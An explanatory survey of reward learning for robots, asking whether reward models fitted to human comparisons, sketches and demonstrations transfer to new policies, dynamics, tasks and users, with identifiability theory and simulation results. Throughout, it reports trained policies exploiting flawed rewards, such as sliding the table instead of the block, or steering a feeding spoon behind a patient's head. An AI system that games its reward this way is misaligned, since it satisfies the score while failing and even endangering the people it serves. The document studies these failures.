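# Do robot reward models learned from human judgements transfer to new tasks and new users?

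## What is a learned reward, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Reward learning is a way of telling a robot what to do without writing the goal down as a formula. People judge the robot's behaviour, either live or in recordings. A program fits a numerical score to their judgements, and the robot then practises until its behaviour earns a high score. This score is a reward function, commonly called a reward model when a program learns it from data, usually as a neural network. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters whether a reward model still works after a change of robot, task or people.

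### Reinforcement learning on a robot

When a robot arm has to place a cup on a table, the state of the arm and its surroundings includes the angles of the joints, the position and tilt of the cup, and the height of the table. In each state the arm takes an action, such as moving the gripper at a certain speed. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and the action, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) write as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is a record of what happened over a stretch of time, either as states and actions or as video.

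The reward function assigns a number to every step. For the cup, it might give +1 for each step in which the cup stands upright on the table and −5 for each step in which it is tipping over. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the return, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. The textbook version, described in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), includes a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For clips of a few seconds, the plain sum is enough.

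Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite a case that Joy Chopra reported in 2018, in which a simulated robot that was meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the table instead. Farama's documentation for a related block-pushing task shows how this could happen. One version of that task's reward is minus the distance between the block and its target. The formula has no term for the table, so moving the table to bring the block nearer to the target scores as well as pushing the block there. Chopra fixed the table in place, which corrected this fault but left the designer to find any others. Palan and colleagues also mention a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles.

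### What people can tell a robot

The usual alternative is to have people judge behaviour and infer the reward from their answers. The simplest judgement is a comparison, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long. People could also answer that the two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The hired judges took three to five seconds per pair on average. The team chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

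Two-way comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, and a badly chosen question yields less. For example, nobody can say whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. People comparing videos can also judge only what is visible. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty for large motor torques from their simulated tasks, since a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

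A rating scores one trajectory on its own, say from 1 to 10. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) fits a reward model to such scores by squared error, so that the model's total over a clip is close to the judge's number. In principle, ratings hold more information than comparisons, provided the judge keeps to a steady scale over hundreds of clips. The paper's experiments mostly don't test this condition, because a program produced all the labels by sorting the true returns into ten bins of equal width. With these error-free labels, no form of feedback did best in all ten simulated environments. Scores for groups of similar states and actions did well in most of them, while demonstrations did best in one swimming task.

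Scale feedback falls between a comparison and a rating, because the person compares two paths and also indicates how much better one is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) show a person two paths and a slider that runs from −1 to 1. In their example, a robot brings a customer a drink, and the paths differ in what it serves and in whether it reaches over a hot stove or goes around. They model the slider's position as proportional to the difference in return between the paths, until the slider reaches its end. If people made no errors, a plain choice would rule out every reward that ranks the two paths the other way, while an intermediate slider position would rule out far more, namely every reward that gives the wrong size of difference. Because people do make errors, the model includes random noise. The team tested it in a driving simulation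 and in two studies with real users of a robot arm, and learning improved over plain choices in both settings.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, collected denser judgements. A person scrubs through a video of the robot and draws a curve between 0 and 1 showing how far the task has got at each frame. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute. For the cup, the curve would climb as the gripper closes, climb again as the cup nears the table, and drop if the cup slips. Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, but not on the overall scale of their curves, so the team trained the reward model on comparisons between frames of the same episode. If the sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model was trained to score it at least 0.1 higher.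 Sketching suits tasks with visible progress. Cabi and colleagues name walking, which goes in cycles, and tasks that depend on varying speed as poor candidates.

When people give demonstrations, they do the task themselves, by steering the arm or guiding it by hand, rather than judging anything. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward that would explain their behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy equally good (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Each method therefore needs a further assumption to choose among them. Demonstrations also depend on the person's skill. In the data of Cabi and colleagues, about 15% of the human demonstrations had failed at the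 task by the end of the episode.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, described all these signals in a common form. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to choose better ones. In a comparison the set has two options, and in a demonstration it includes everything the person could have done. Pushing the robot's arm or switching it off also counts as a choice, over leaving the robot alone. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this scheme to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another kind of signal, in which the person can move things in the scene instead of pushing the robot.

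### From comparisons to numbers

For comparisons the standard form of this idea is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Call the clips A and B, and write R(A) and R(B) for the returns that the reward model gives them. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the arm sets the cup down gently in clip A, which has a return of 2, and bangs it down in clip B, which has a return of 1. Since exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

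To learn the reward, a program runs this in reverse. It looks for the reward model under which the recorded answers are most probable, that is, the one that maximises the likelihood

L = the product, over all recorded pairs, of P(chosen clip preferred to rejected clip).

In practice the fit minimises −log L, which turns the product into a sum. If the person chose the gentle placement, that pair adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the sum. If the person chose the bang, it adds 1.31, and the fit adjusts the reward more. Christiano and colleagues split a tie evenly between the two clips. They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

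A comparison doesn't fully determine the reward. If both clips have k steps, adding a constant c to the reward of every step leaves the chance unchanged, because both returns rise by kc and the shared factor exp(kc) cancels in the formula. With 50 steps each and c = 0.1, returns of 2 and 1 become 7 and 6, and the chance stays at 73%. But if clip B had only 40 steps, the returns would become 7 and 5, and the chance would rise to 88%.

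So comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues shift theirs to an average of zero. The level doesn't affect training either when every attempt at a task lasts equally long, but it does when an attempt can end early. Suppose the attempt ends once the cup is in place. A reward that is positive at every step then favours a policy that delays placing the cup, and one that is negative at every step favours a policy that places it quickly, though both rewards fit the human judgements equally well. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks, though they did so because an ending gives away information about the goal.

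### How the method reached robots

Researchers had fitted rewards to comparisons for years before 2017, mostly on small problems, and two groups extended this work that year. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the system compose its own questions. It kept a range of possible rewards and built each pair of trajectories so that either answer would rule out as many of them as possible. They tested it in simulated driving and then in a study with real people. Christiano and colleagues replaced compact rewards like these with neural networks and trained simulated robots on them, collecting new comparisons as the behaviour improved. On eight simulated tasks, 700 comparisons brought training close to what the true reward achieved. Answers from people were between half as useful and fully as useful as answers computed from the true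 reward. The exception was a walking task called Ant, where they were more useful, apparently because the judges had been told to favour a robot that stood upright. These human results come from a single run per task. For their best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot that does backflips, the researchers made all 900 comparisons themselves.

Cabi and colleagues then used sketches to train reward models for a real robot arm, with between 585 and 1,201 sketched episodes for each task. They used each model to score a store of old recordings, most of which the robot had made while doing other things. A policy trained on these scored recordings, without further practice on the robot, lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%. With green objects that were not in the training data, it succeeded in 50% and 40% of trials. Each condition had only ten starting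 positions, so the percentages are rough. The old recordings were essential, since policies trained only on recordings of the task itself failed almost every time.

### Four changes a reward may have to survive

A learned reward transfers if it can train good behaviour in a new setting without being relearned. The new setting can differ from the original in four ways, and transfer across one kind of difference is only weak evidence of transfer across the others.

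The mildest change is a new policy in the same task. The judges of the cup-placing arm saw clips from whatever policies existed at the time, perhaps clumsy ones. Training on the reward then produces behaviour that none of them saw, which the reward model must also score. In Cabi and colleagues' early rounds, policies settled on behaviour that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. They called these errors "delusions" and removed them with new sketches, typically over two or three rounds. Christiano and colleagues found something similar when they collected all comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, with computed labels in place of human ones, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to endless rallies. Both teams succeeded by collecting more judgements during training, so their results are poor evidence that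 a reward model can work for new policies without them.

New dynamics are a larger change. The cup may be heavier, the table slippery, or the motors weak with age. The person still wants the same thing, but the robot has to act differently to achieve it. A learned reward that was faultless in the old setting can fail here because it may contain potential shaping, an added term that leaves the best policy unchanged under one set of dynamics but can lead to a worse policy under another.

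The right reward may change with a new task or a new robot. An arm that has to hang the cup on a hook should still avoid spills and collisions, but the part of the reward about the table top no longer applies. Cabi and colleagues reused recordings across tasks but learned a new reward for each one, so they did not attempt to transfer the reward itself. With a new robot, if the reward model works from camera images, a different gripper in the image may change the score even though the cup is in the right place.

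The last change is a new user. One user may want the cup set down quickly and another quietly, so a reward fitted to the first, or to a mixture of the two, can be wrong for the second even if it was learned correctly.

### Why a reward should outlast a policy

Researchers had reason to hope that a learned reward would transfer, because it describes the goal rather than how to reach it in one situation, as a policy does. If someone raises the table by ten centimetres, a policy that lowers the gripper to the old height drives the cup into the wood. A reward for leaving the cup upright on the table still applies, and the robot can use it to practise again and find the new movement. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a slight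 change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward at most needs extending to new states. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call the policy "a less portable representation for transfer".

The argument is convincing for the true reward, which expresses what the person wants. But a learned reward is an estimate from a limited set of trajectories, and a neural network outputs a number for an unfamiliar state even when its training data contains nothing relevant. Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2017 that what the system learns depends strongly on the training environments and trajectories, which is why they chose the questions carefully.

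Palan and colleagues found that rewards learned from demonstrations alone often failed when a real robot arm faced a new layout. Fifteen people taught the arm to reach a goal, keep low and avoid a box. Each taught it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preference questions. The researchers trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward, then tried it in a layout different from the one used for teaching. With the demonstration-only reward, the arm in many cases did not even set off towards the goal. That reward put too much weight on staying away from the box, which did no harm in the original layout. In one of the test layouts the box was closer to the arm, and the penalty for passing it was greater than anything the arm could gain by reaching the goal. The rewards that also used preference questions had this problem much less, and participants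 judged that the arm did the task better with them. Palan and colleagues expected more varied training layouts and better-chosen features to help the demonstration-only rewards too, but they did not test this.

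## When does theory guarantee that a reward survives a change of environment?

An error in a learned reward, like the one about the box in Palan and colleagues' study, can go unnoticed in one environment and do harm in another. Theorists study this problem in general by asking which rewards fit everything a person could ever show or say in one environment, and whether all of those rewards also train good behaviour in a different one. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, except perhaps for changes that make no difference. Having too little data causes further errors beyond those described here.

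### Potential shaping

The best-known change that goes unnoticed is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Then replace the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The robot receives the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and each receipt cancels against the next payment. If the attempt goes on for ever, or ends in a state with potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this holds under any dynamics.

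The proof requires a reward that depends on the next state. Many reward models score only the state and the action, so a shaping term in them implicitly assumes where each action leads. Suppose an arm accepts two commands. "Left" pushes the cup onto a coaster, "right" pushes it onto bare wood, and the attempt ends one step later. The person values the coaster at 10 and the wood at 6, and doesn't care about the push itself, so the original reward comes only in the last step. Without discounting, and with a potential of 10 for the coaster and 0 for every other state, the shaped reward is 10 for the left command and 0 for the right one. In the last step it is 0 for the coaster (10 − 10) and 6 for the wood, so the returns are still 10 and 6.

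Now a technician refits the motor with its wires crossed, so that "left" pushes the cup onto the wood and "right" onto the coaster. A reward model that scores only states and actions still gives the left command a reward of 10.

| Command | True return, original wiring | Learned return, original wiring | True return, crossed wiring | Learned return, crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
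| Right | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that trains on the learned reward now chooses "left" and puts the cup on the bare wood every time. A model that takes the next state as an input could give the correct score of 0 to a left command that ends on the wood. But no left command ended there with the original wiring, so the data would contain no examples from which to learn that score.

### What demonstrations and comparisons can fix

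Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data cannot determine about the reward, even when the learner has an unlimited amount of it. A perfect demonstrator's behaviour reveals the least, because it shows only which actions are best in the states the demonstrator visits. Any reward that makes the same actions best fits this data, so the wood could be worth 6 or 9.99.

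A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none, provided the mistakes follow a known rule. The usual rule makes small mistakes common and large ones rare, so their frequencies show how much better one action is than another. For the states the demonstrator can reach, the reward can then vary in only two ways without changing the demonstrations. One is potential shaping. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Suppose the left command lands the cup on the coaster nine times in ten and on the wood once. The demonstrator gives the command before knowing the outcome, so only its average reward affects the choice. The true reward for the command is 0 wherever the cup lands. A reward of −100 for landing on the coaster and +900 for landing on the wood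 also averages 0, so it predicts the same demonstrations.

Comparisons remove this second freedom, because the judge sees how each push ended. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment, up to potential shaping. They would rule out both −100 and +900.

Comparisons of fragments reveal even more about the reward. If clips show only the push, a left push and a right push both have a return of 0 under the true reward, so a judge picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward their returns are 10 and 0, so the judge would pick the left push almost every time. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot reveal this difference, because the totals are 10 and 6 under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the whole reward, except for events that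 cannot happen in the environment. Their proof allows very flexible questions, including whether a single step is better than nothing at all. Comparisons of clips of equal length, as in Christiano and colleagues' study, cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step.

The proof also assumes that judges score only what happens in the clip. If a judge instead prefers the left push because the cup is heading for the coaster, their answer matches what the shaped reward predicts. A program fitted to such answers learns the shaping along with the goal.

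Judges who never make mistakes would reveal less about a reward than judges who sometimes do. A judge who always prefers a drink on a coaster to one on bare wood, and one on bare wood to a spill, reveals only a ranking. That ranking does not settle whether using the coaster is worth a 10% risk of a spill, which matters to any robot with imperfect control. In the Bradley-Terry model, the share of "wrong" answers shows how far apart two returns are, but this depends on people making errors in exactly the way the model assumes.

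A reward learned from comparisons can therefore remain valid after a change that invalidates one learned from demonstrations. Suppose wear makes the push miss more often, but every outcome that is possible now was also possible before. A reward model that takes the next state as an input and is fitted to unlimited comparisons then differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which in that form leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. This guarantee requires the old environment to have produced every relevant outcome at least occasionally. In a simulator without randomness, each command has only one outcome, so crossed wires produce events that no judge has ever compared.

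### Why demonstrations in one environment carry no guarantee

Demonstrations can also fail after a tiny change in the dynamics. With the rewards of −100 and +900, if the left push reaches the coaster 89 times in 100 instead of 90, the average reward rises from 0 to 10 (−89 + 99). With −1,000 and +9,000, it would rise to 100. The demonstrations don't limit the size of these rewards, so a slight change in the dynamics can produce an error of any size, in either direction.

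Skalse and Abate (2024) turned this into an impossibility result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The result covers the standard models of a demonstrator, including the one that assumes perfect behaviour and the two usual ones that allow for mistakes. If the dynamics differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly give the wrong policy when optimised in the new environment. The worst of them are as far from the true reward as the paper's distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect whenever the robot's actions influence what happens next.

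This rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a typical learned reward fails. A learning program that favours small, smooth rewards is unlikely to learn −1,000 and +9,000. The result for changed dynamics also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible and only the problem of shaping remains, as with the crossed wires. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a local guarantee for rewards of this kind that are limited in size. A reward learned from one expert loses little under new dynamics that are close enough to the old ones.

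### Two ways out

One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. In the cup example, both commands start from the same state, one leading to the coaster and the other to the wood. A shaping term that cannot depend on the command must give those two places the same potential, so it cannot favour "left". If the actions differ enough in their effects across all states, the only shaping left is a constant, which is harmless in tasks that never end early. However, a state-only reward cannot include a penalty on the action itself, such as one on motor torque. If the demonstrator cares about torque, the program has to account for their caution through some property of the states, and that account may fail in a new environment.

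The other remedy is to watch experts pursue the same goal under two sets of dynamics. An operator who knows about the crossed wires would mostly use "left" before the refit and "right" after it. The misleading reward in the table predicts "left" both times, so the second set of demonstrations refutes it.

How different must the two environments be? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to a calculation, building on a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch. They start from an expert who makes mistakes of the usual kind. If π(a|s) is the share of visits to state s in which the expert takes action a, then every reward that fits has the form

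r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the known level of randomness, T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The function v is arbitrary, so it adds one unknown per state. A second expert gives another expression for the same reward, with different dynamics and a different v. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action, with 2N unknowns in total if there are N states. Adding a constant to the reward never changes an expert's behaviour, so the equations cannot determine that constant. The two experts therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2N − 1, meaning that 2N − 1 of the equations are independent.

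Rolland and colleagues checked the condition with simulated experts. With 18 states and randomly generated dynamics, the condition requires a rank of 35, which was reached in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 cells, observing two experts was enough when one's moves went astray with probability 0.2 and the other's with probability 0.4. Two experts with different discount factors were also enough in the same grid.

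No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if something in the scene moves regardless of what the robot does. For example, if a person walks in and out of the kitchen while the arm works, a reward with a bonus of 5 whenever the person is in the room fits the experts' behaviour as well as one without, because the arm collects the bonus whatever it does. For the same reason, the bonus is harmless as long as the arm cannot influence the person. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular new environment, namely that an expert in that environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. In a simulated 400-state grid with changing winds, four experts were enough for transfer to new winds, though the reward remained ambiguous.

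Knowing in advance what the reward can contain also helps. In a model of an investing firm, again with 400 states and productivity that changes on its own, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Once the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities, the behaviour of two experts was enough to identify it exactly.

### When two environments barely differ

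The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built a small example in which the condition is met but the learned reward is still as wrong as it could be. The example has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the robot does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

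Suppose the program learns a reward of −1 for every step in state 1, the exact negative of the true reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so an expert acts at random under either reward and the learned reward fits perfectly. In the second, only one action in one state has any effect. With β = 0.01, an expert who wants to be in state 1 takes action 0 in that state about 49.8% of the time, and an expert who wants to avoid state 1 takes it about 50.2% of the time. Telling the two experts apart with 95% confidence would take well over 100,000 observed choices in that state.

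In a third environment the difference becomes large. Action 0 keeps the robot in state 0, while action 1 moves it to state 1, which it then never leaves. Under the negative reward, the robot stays in state 0 with a probability of about 96% at each step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81, averaged over the two starting states, and the best policy achieves about 16.2. Both figures include the bonus for varied behaviour that this theory uses to model an expert's randomness. The paper's printed formula for this environment describes a slightly different rule, which would give a loss of only about 1.14, but the rule described here gives 4.81. Both the true reward and its negative depend only on the state, so the first remedy would not have prevented the error.

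Their remedy is to measure how different the environments are. The shaping terms that cannot be detected in one environment form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all possible rewards. With experts in two environments, the difference between the learned reward and the true one must lie close to both subspaces. The region close to both is small if the subspaces cross at a wide angle, but stretches far from the crossing point if they are almost parallel. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The first is always zero here, because constant rewards belong to both subspaces, so the relevant angle is the second, θ.

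Let ε̂ be the most that either expert falls short of the best policy under the learned reward. The loss in any new environment is then at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). Narrowing θ from 90 to 10 degrees loosens this bound by a factor of about 66. In the two-state example, θ approaches zero as β does.

A test with simulated experts in a small grid was consistent with the theory. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learned reward was then tested under a south wind and with the actions rearranged. Stronger winds produced a wider angle and better transfer. The guarantee is too loose to predict how well a reward will transfer. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and the randomness of the two-state example, its constant includes a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The angle can still help in choosing between pairs of training environments.

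### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Changing a robot's surroundings is often easier than collecting another demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a laboratory that varies the placement, mass or friction of objects, and a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. Their program chooses the dynamics under which the expert performs next. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those under which the expert's behaviour would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

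After n rounds, the loss under the worst of the available dynamics falls roughly as 1/n. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, not on how many environments are available. Under dynamics outside the available set, further error can remain however many demonstrations are given, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

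In simulated mazes with 49 cells, actively choosing mazes took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that a fixed rotation through 100 mazes reached with 100. This result came from a variant that skips the method's first phase, and the guarantee does not cover that variant. The full method did not outperform any of the alternatives early on, but it caught up with the variant after about 60 demonstrations. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable cell was better than another.

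The gain depends on how the environments differ. Choosing among them did not help when they all gave the same information about the reward, and when all were about equally distinct, the program ended up close to a plain rotation. It gained most from mixed sets. Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations on mixed sets. It was 0.126 for the variant, 0.136 for the full method and 0.196 for the rotation. Rewards learned under a single set of dynamics had a loss of 0.244, worse than the 0.200 for copying the expert's policy. A reward is usually argued to survive a change of environment better than a policy does, but in this test it did not when all the demonstrations came from one environment.

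### What other kinds of feedback add

These results on several environments all concern demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* extends them to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a goal or contact with lava. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each piece of feedback rules out any weights that would score the rejected trajectory above the chosen one.

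With unlimited answers, comparisons narrow the range of possible reward weights more than any of the other three kinds of answer, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points. But when a simulated teacher gave only five answers, all of one kind, demonstrations narrowed the range most, because one demonstration compares the chosen action with every alternative in each state it passes through.

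Even unlimited feedback of every kind cannot make up for an environment that lacks variety. If no possible path in a layout touches lava, comparisons made there cannot determine the reward's weight on lava. The paper's method therefore picks layouts first, each time choosing the one that adds the most new constraints on the reward, and then picks questions within them. In two kinds of grid, ten of the 50 layouts were used only for testing. On these, the learned rewards had no loss in the plain grids and almost none in the lava grids. Spreading the same number of answers at random over the layouts led to a clearly higher loss.

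The most useful type of random question depended on the task. In the lava grids, emergency stops taught more than comparisons, because a stop usually came just before the robot entered lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. The teacher in all these tests is a program that knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training layout. The results therefore show what well-chosen layouts and questions can achieve, and a person choosing by intuition would probably achieve less.

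### From small grids to robots

None of these six papers collected data from people or used a physical robot. The largest environment in their experiments has 400 states. An arm with seven joints has ten million states, even if each joint is divided into only ten positions. Checking the rank condition and computing the angles also require a table of transition probabilities for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues show how to verify the condition from estimated probabilities, but the estimates have to be accurate, because small errors can change the rank.

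Known features are also a strong assumption. They work if the list of features includes everything the person cares about, but a reward model that scores camera images has no such list. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the new environment contains mostly states the old one never reached, the learned reward there depends mainly on how the learning program extrapolates.

The theory of demonstrations also requires experts to behave almost as the model assumes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, allow for experts who fall short of the best policy, but this adds an error that grows with the shortfall. Other mismatches are harder to handle. Skalse and Abate prove that the inference loses its guarantee if the demonstrator plans with different dynamics or a different discount factor from those the program assumes. For example, someone who misjudges how slippery the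 table is while steering an arm is planning with different dynamics.

All the results on several environments also keep the goal and the available actions the same. They can apply to a heavier cup or a worn motor, but not to a new gripper with different actions or a user who wants something different. Within those limits, they support Palan and colleagues' expectation that more varied training layouts would have helped their arm. The results also imply that the layouts need to differ in what they reveal about the reward, since the arm would have learned no more about the box from ten layouts that all leave it far away than from one.

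## Can a reward that predicts judgements well still train the wrong behaviour?

A learned reward is usually checked by setting some comparisons aside and counting how many it predicts correctly. A reward that passes this check can still fail after even the mildest change, a new policy for the same task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this failure reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A misidentified reward has a low error on held-out comparisons, but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward.

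A reward model can predict judgements well and still train the wrong behaviour, because it is tested on different behaviour from what the policy finds in training. Held-out comparisons usually come from the same set of trajectories as the training comparisons, whereas a policy in training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model scores 99 ways of moving correctly and greatly overrates a hundredth, which almost never occurs in the recordings. The error barely lowers held-out accuracy, but a well-trained policy will move that way every time.

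### Three simulated tasks

Tien and colleagues studied simulations of a two-jointed arm reaching for a target and an assistive robot feeding a person with a spoon or scratching an itch on a person's arm. They treated each simulator's built-in reward formula as the true reward. They trained an expert policy on it, then replaced between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones, in steps of 20%. The resulting 324 trajectories ranged from skilled to aimless and formed 52,326 pairs. A program compared the true returns in each pair and labelled them all without error. The researchers fitted a neural network to these labels, froze it, and used it as the reward to train a new policy for a million steps.

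| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The success rates are averages over three runs. They reflect a fault in the learned reward rather than poor reinforcement learning, because the new policies scored very well on that reward. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

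More data helped in one of the three tasks. Feeding succeeded 6% of the time with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140, and 60% with the full set. Scratching stayed at about 1% or below throughout, and reaching never rose above 10%.

### Behind the patient's head

The feeding task shows most clearly how this happens. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance between spoon and mouth. One of the network's inputs is y, the spoon's position along a line from the front of the face to the back of the head, which is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The distance penalty along this line is −|y|, which equals y when the spoon is in front of the mouth. With the spoon 30 cm away, both are −30, and at the mouth both are 0.

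Almost all the recorded spoons approached from the front, where −|y| and y are equal, so training on the comparisons did little to favour −|y| over y. Twenty centimetres behind the mouth, however, −|y| is −20 and y is +20, which is higher than the score for feeding the person. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The researchers measured how the learned reward changed with each input and found that it rose with y at a nearly constant rate, whereas a correct reward would fall once the spoon had passed the mouth.

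Skalse and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here because it assumes unlimited comparisons. A finite set of recordings contains mostly common events, so it is likely to have few examples of rare ones, such as a spoon ending up behind a person's head.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This hardly mattered within the recordings, where the reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But a spinning arm moves much faster than any arm in the recordings, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

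### What makes the failure more likely

Joint speed is a distractor, an input that has no effect on the true reward but happens to vary with it. In the reaching task, the joint angles and the target's coordinates were also distractors. The trained policy did better as the researchers removed distractors, and far better when none were left. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which affects the true reward.

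Training can also fail when the reward model lacks an input that the judgements depend on. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs, the robot succeeded at feeding 4% of the time, against 97% with a fully informed reward model. It brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without the food in its inputs, still succeeded 99% of the time. The remaining inputs were therefore enough to learn the task, but not enough for the reward model to learn what made one trajectory better than another. The same could happen on a real robot whenever a judge notices something that the robot's sensors don't record.

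In the scratching task, the network failed even though its inputs contained everything it needed to identify a scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. More data and larger networks didn't fix the failure, but performance improved drastically once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. Larger networks brought no reliable gain in the other tasks either. On EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour but further from it on the trained policy's behaviour.

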